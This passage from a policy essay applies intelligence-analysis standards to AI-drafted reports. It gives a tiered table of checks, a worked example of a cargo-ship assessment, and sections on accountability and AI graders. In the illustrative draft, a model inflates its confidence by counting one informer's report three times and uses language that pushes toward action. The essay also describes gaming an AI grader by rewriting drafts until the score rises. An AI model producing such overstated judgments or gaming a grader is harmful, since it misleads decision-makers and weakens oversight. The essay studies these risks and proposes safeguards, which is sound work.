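The sentence about tools that keep no record is meant to cover the public chatbots that ICD 505 mostly exempts. The table shows how an agency could apply the four clauses at each level.

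| Remedy | Routine summary | Policy advice | Possible use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and confidence | Any key judgments | All key judgments | All key judgments, with the evidence that could change them |
| Model panel | Optional | When a model drafted a key judgment | Always, with a specialist checking unanimous answers too |
| AI red team | A random sample | When a model drafted a key judgment and rated it highly probable | Always |
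| Audit trail | Automatic log | Log, with a short extract for the reader | Log and extract, after an independent officer has compared the text with its sources |

Length should not create an exemption, as it would in S. 4615, because a 100-word report can start a military operation.

Suppose an agency issues 50 products a day: 40 routine summaries that each take a person 1 minute to check, 9 pieces of policy advice that each take 20 minutes, and 1 report that could lead to the use of force and takes 2 hours. The checks would take less than 6 hours a day in total. Applying the strictest checks to everything would take 100 hours. The real times may be quite different, but an agency can measure them in a trial before making the rules compulsory.

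### One judgment, written twice

Imagine that a cargo ship called the *Meridian* is on its way to a port whose government the United States suspects of seeking nuclear weapons. An analyst gives a model five documents. The manifest lists 40 crates of "rotor assemblies" for a trading company. An informer at the port of departure claims to have seen a crate labelled as centrifuge rotors. An allied report and a database entry both repeat the informer's claim without naming its origin. A purchase record shows that the buyer has ordered pump parts twice before. The model writes:

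> We assess with high confidence that the *Meridian* is almost certainly carrying centrifuge rotors for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Three separate reports place the rotors on board, and the ship's manifest confirms a consignment of rotor assemblies. The use of a trading company is consistent with efforts to evade sanctions. We considered a civilian explanation but judge it unlikely given the weight of the evidence. The ship will reach port within 36 hours, leaving little time to intervene.

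A hurried grader might score this well. It opens with a clear message, gives a likelihood and a confidence level, cites sources and mentions an alternative. Its only obvious fault is putting the likelihood and the confidence level in the same sentence, which ICD 203 forbids.

A reader can find the serious faults only by comparing the paragraph with the documents. The three reports come from one informer. The manifest doesn't confirm anything about centrifuges, since pumps have rotors too. None of the documents mentions a weapons programme. The remark about evading sanctions is the kind of characterisation that McMahon warns about, because ordinary buyers also use trading companies. The paragraph dismisses the civilian explanation without mentioning the pump orders, which are the best evidence for it. The phrase "a narrow window to intervene" encourages a particular decision.

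Under the adapted standards, the analyst might write:

> The *Meridian* is unlikely (20–45%) to be carrying centrifuge rotors, but the chance is far above the 1% for an average ship on this route. This is mainly because one informer, whose reliability we do not know, reported seeing a crate with that label. An allied report and a database entry repeat the claim without adding independent evidence. The manifest lists 40 crates of "rotor assemblies", which could be pump parts that the buyer has ordered twice before. No source mentions a weapons programme. Our confidence is low. We expect the exporter's packing list by 18:00 today, and it could move the likelihood close to 0% or 100%. The ship is due in port in 36 hours. A model drafted this judgment and originally rated it almost certain that the ship was carrying centrifuge rotors. A second model, which we assigned to object, found that the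 three reports had the same origin. We checked, agreed and lowered the likelihood. An officer who did not work on the draft compared this text with the sources.

The likelihood fell because the analyst stopped counting one report three times. As in the earlier example of circular reporting, assume 1 in 100 ships carries rotors and a report like the informer's multiplies the odds by 10. Suppose the manifest multiplies them by 5, once the buyer's pump orders are taken into account. Counting the original report once gives odds of 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. Treating the three reports as independent gives odds of 5,000 to 99, or 98%.

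A product at this level would also need a model panel. If three models read these documents and all called the shipment almost certain, the analyst would keep their answers in the audit trail but leave their agreement out of the text, unless the agency had a record of how often the models were right when they agreed.

The second version is about twice as long, which is a real drawback for a commander with a lot to read. But its first sentence contains both the likelihood and the main evidence, so a briefer can repeat that sentence alone without misleading anyone. The commander may still decide to act. A one-in-three chance of centrifuge rotors is a good reason to track the ship and ask the port for help, and perhaps to do more if the packing list doesn't arrive.

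### Who answers for text that no human wrote

McMahon, ODNI and the CETaS study all give responsibility to people, though CETaS assigns it to both the analyst and the team that produces the assessment. For practical purposes, they are right that a model can't be accountable, because an agency can retrain or replace a model but can't question it under oath or expect it to resign.

Existing wording could still leave a gap when an AI agent searches the files, writes a report and sends it out. The objectivity standard in S. 4615, like the one in ICD 203, describes how "an analyst" must behave. If a product has no analyst, it is unclear who has to meet that standard. The simplest remedy is to forbid the release of any product without a named approver:

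> A named officer shall approve every product before release. The officer shall be able to explain the evidence for each key judgment, and the main evidence against it, without asking the model that wrote the product.

An approver can also become a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An officer who approves 40 products in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to read a page but not to check its sources. If one of them turns out to be wrong, much of the fault belongs to whoever set the workload.

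People should be responsible for the parts of the process they control. The approver should answer for the judgment and for checking it against the evidence. The agency's leaders should answer for choosing the model, testing it on the kind of work it will be used for, and giving approvers enough time. The person who requested the analysis should answer for a leading question or a selective set of documents. An audit trail makes it possible to tell these failures apart.

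Accreditation, which Hughes and colleagues propose, would clarify the agency's share of the responsibility, because somebody would have to certify that a system was fit for a particular task. The certificate needs an expiry date because developers often replace models, and a new version may do worse on a task the old one handled well.

### Whether an AI may grade compliance

Human graders examine a sample of products after publication, whereas software could check every draft before release. Some checks are mechanical, such as verifying that each likelihood term matches its percentage range, that quotations appear in the cited documents, and that nobody has mixed a confidence level with a likelihood. With a good audit trail, software can also flag citations that share one origin. These checks would have caught two faults in the first *Meridian* paragraph in seconds.

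Judging the quality of the reasoning is harder. Human graders working alone agreed poorly in the Melbourne experiment, and a model could probably be more consistent. But it could also make the same error every time, such as rewarding every report that has a section on alternatives. An AI grader may also share the drafting model's mistakes, as the leading models did when they judged AI-written answers. If both models wrongly treat the three reports on the *Meridian* as independent evidence, the grader will rate the draft highly for its sourcing.

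The incentives could make this worse. S. 4615 would require agencies to develop compliance measures and use them to evaluate individual performance. An analyst whose appraisal depends on an AI grader's score has a reason to ask a model to rewrite each draft until the score goes up.

An AI grader can still be useful if its powers are limited. It could send back any draft that fails a mechanical check and flag possible reasoning problems for a person to consider, but only a person could approve the product. The grader should come from a different developer than the drafting model. Agencies should keep its scores out of performance reviews and out of the products, where a label such as "meets ICD 203" would give readers one more reason to defer.

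People would also need to grade a random sample of the products without seeing the AI's scores. As with red teams, the agency should plant errors in some of the products. If the graders find errors in products that the AI scored highly, the agency will know which checks to stop trusting.
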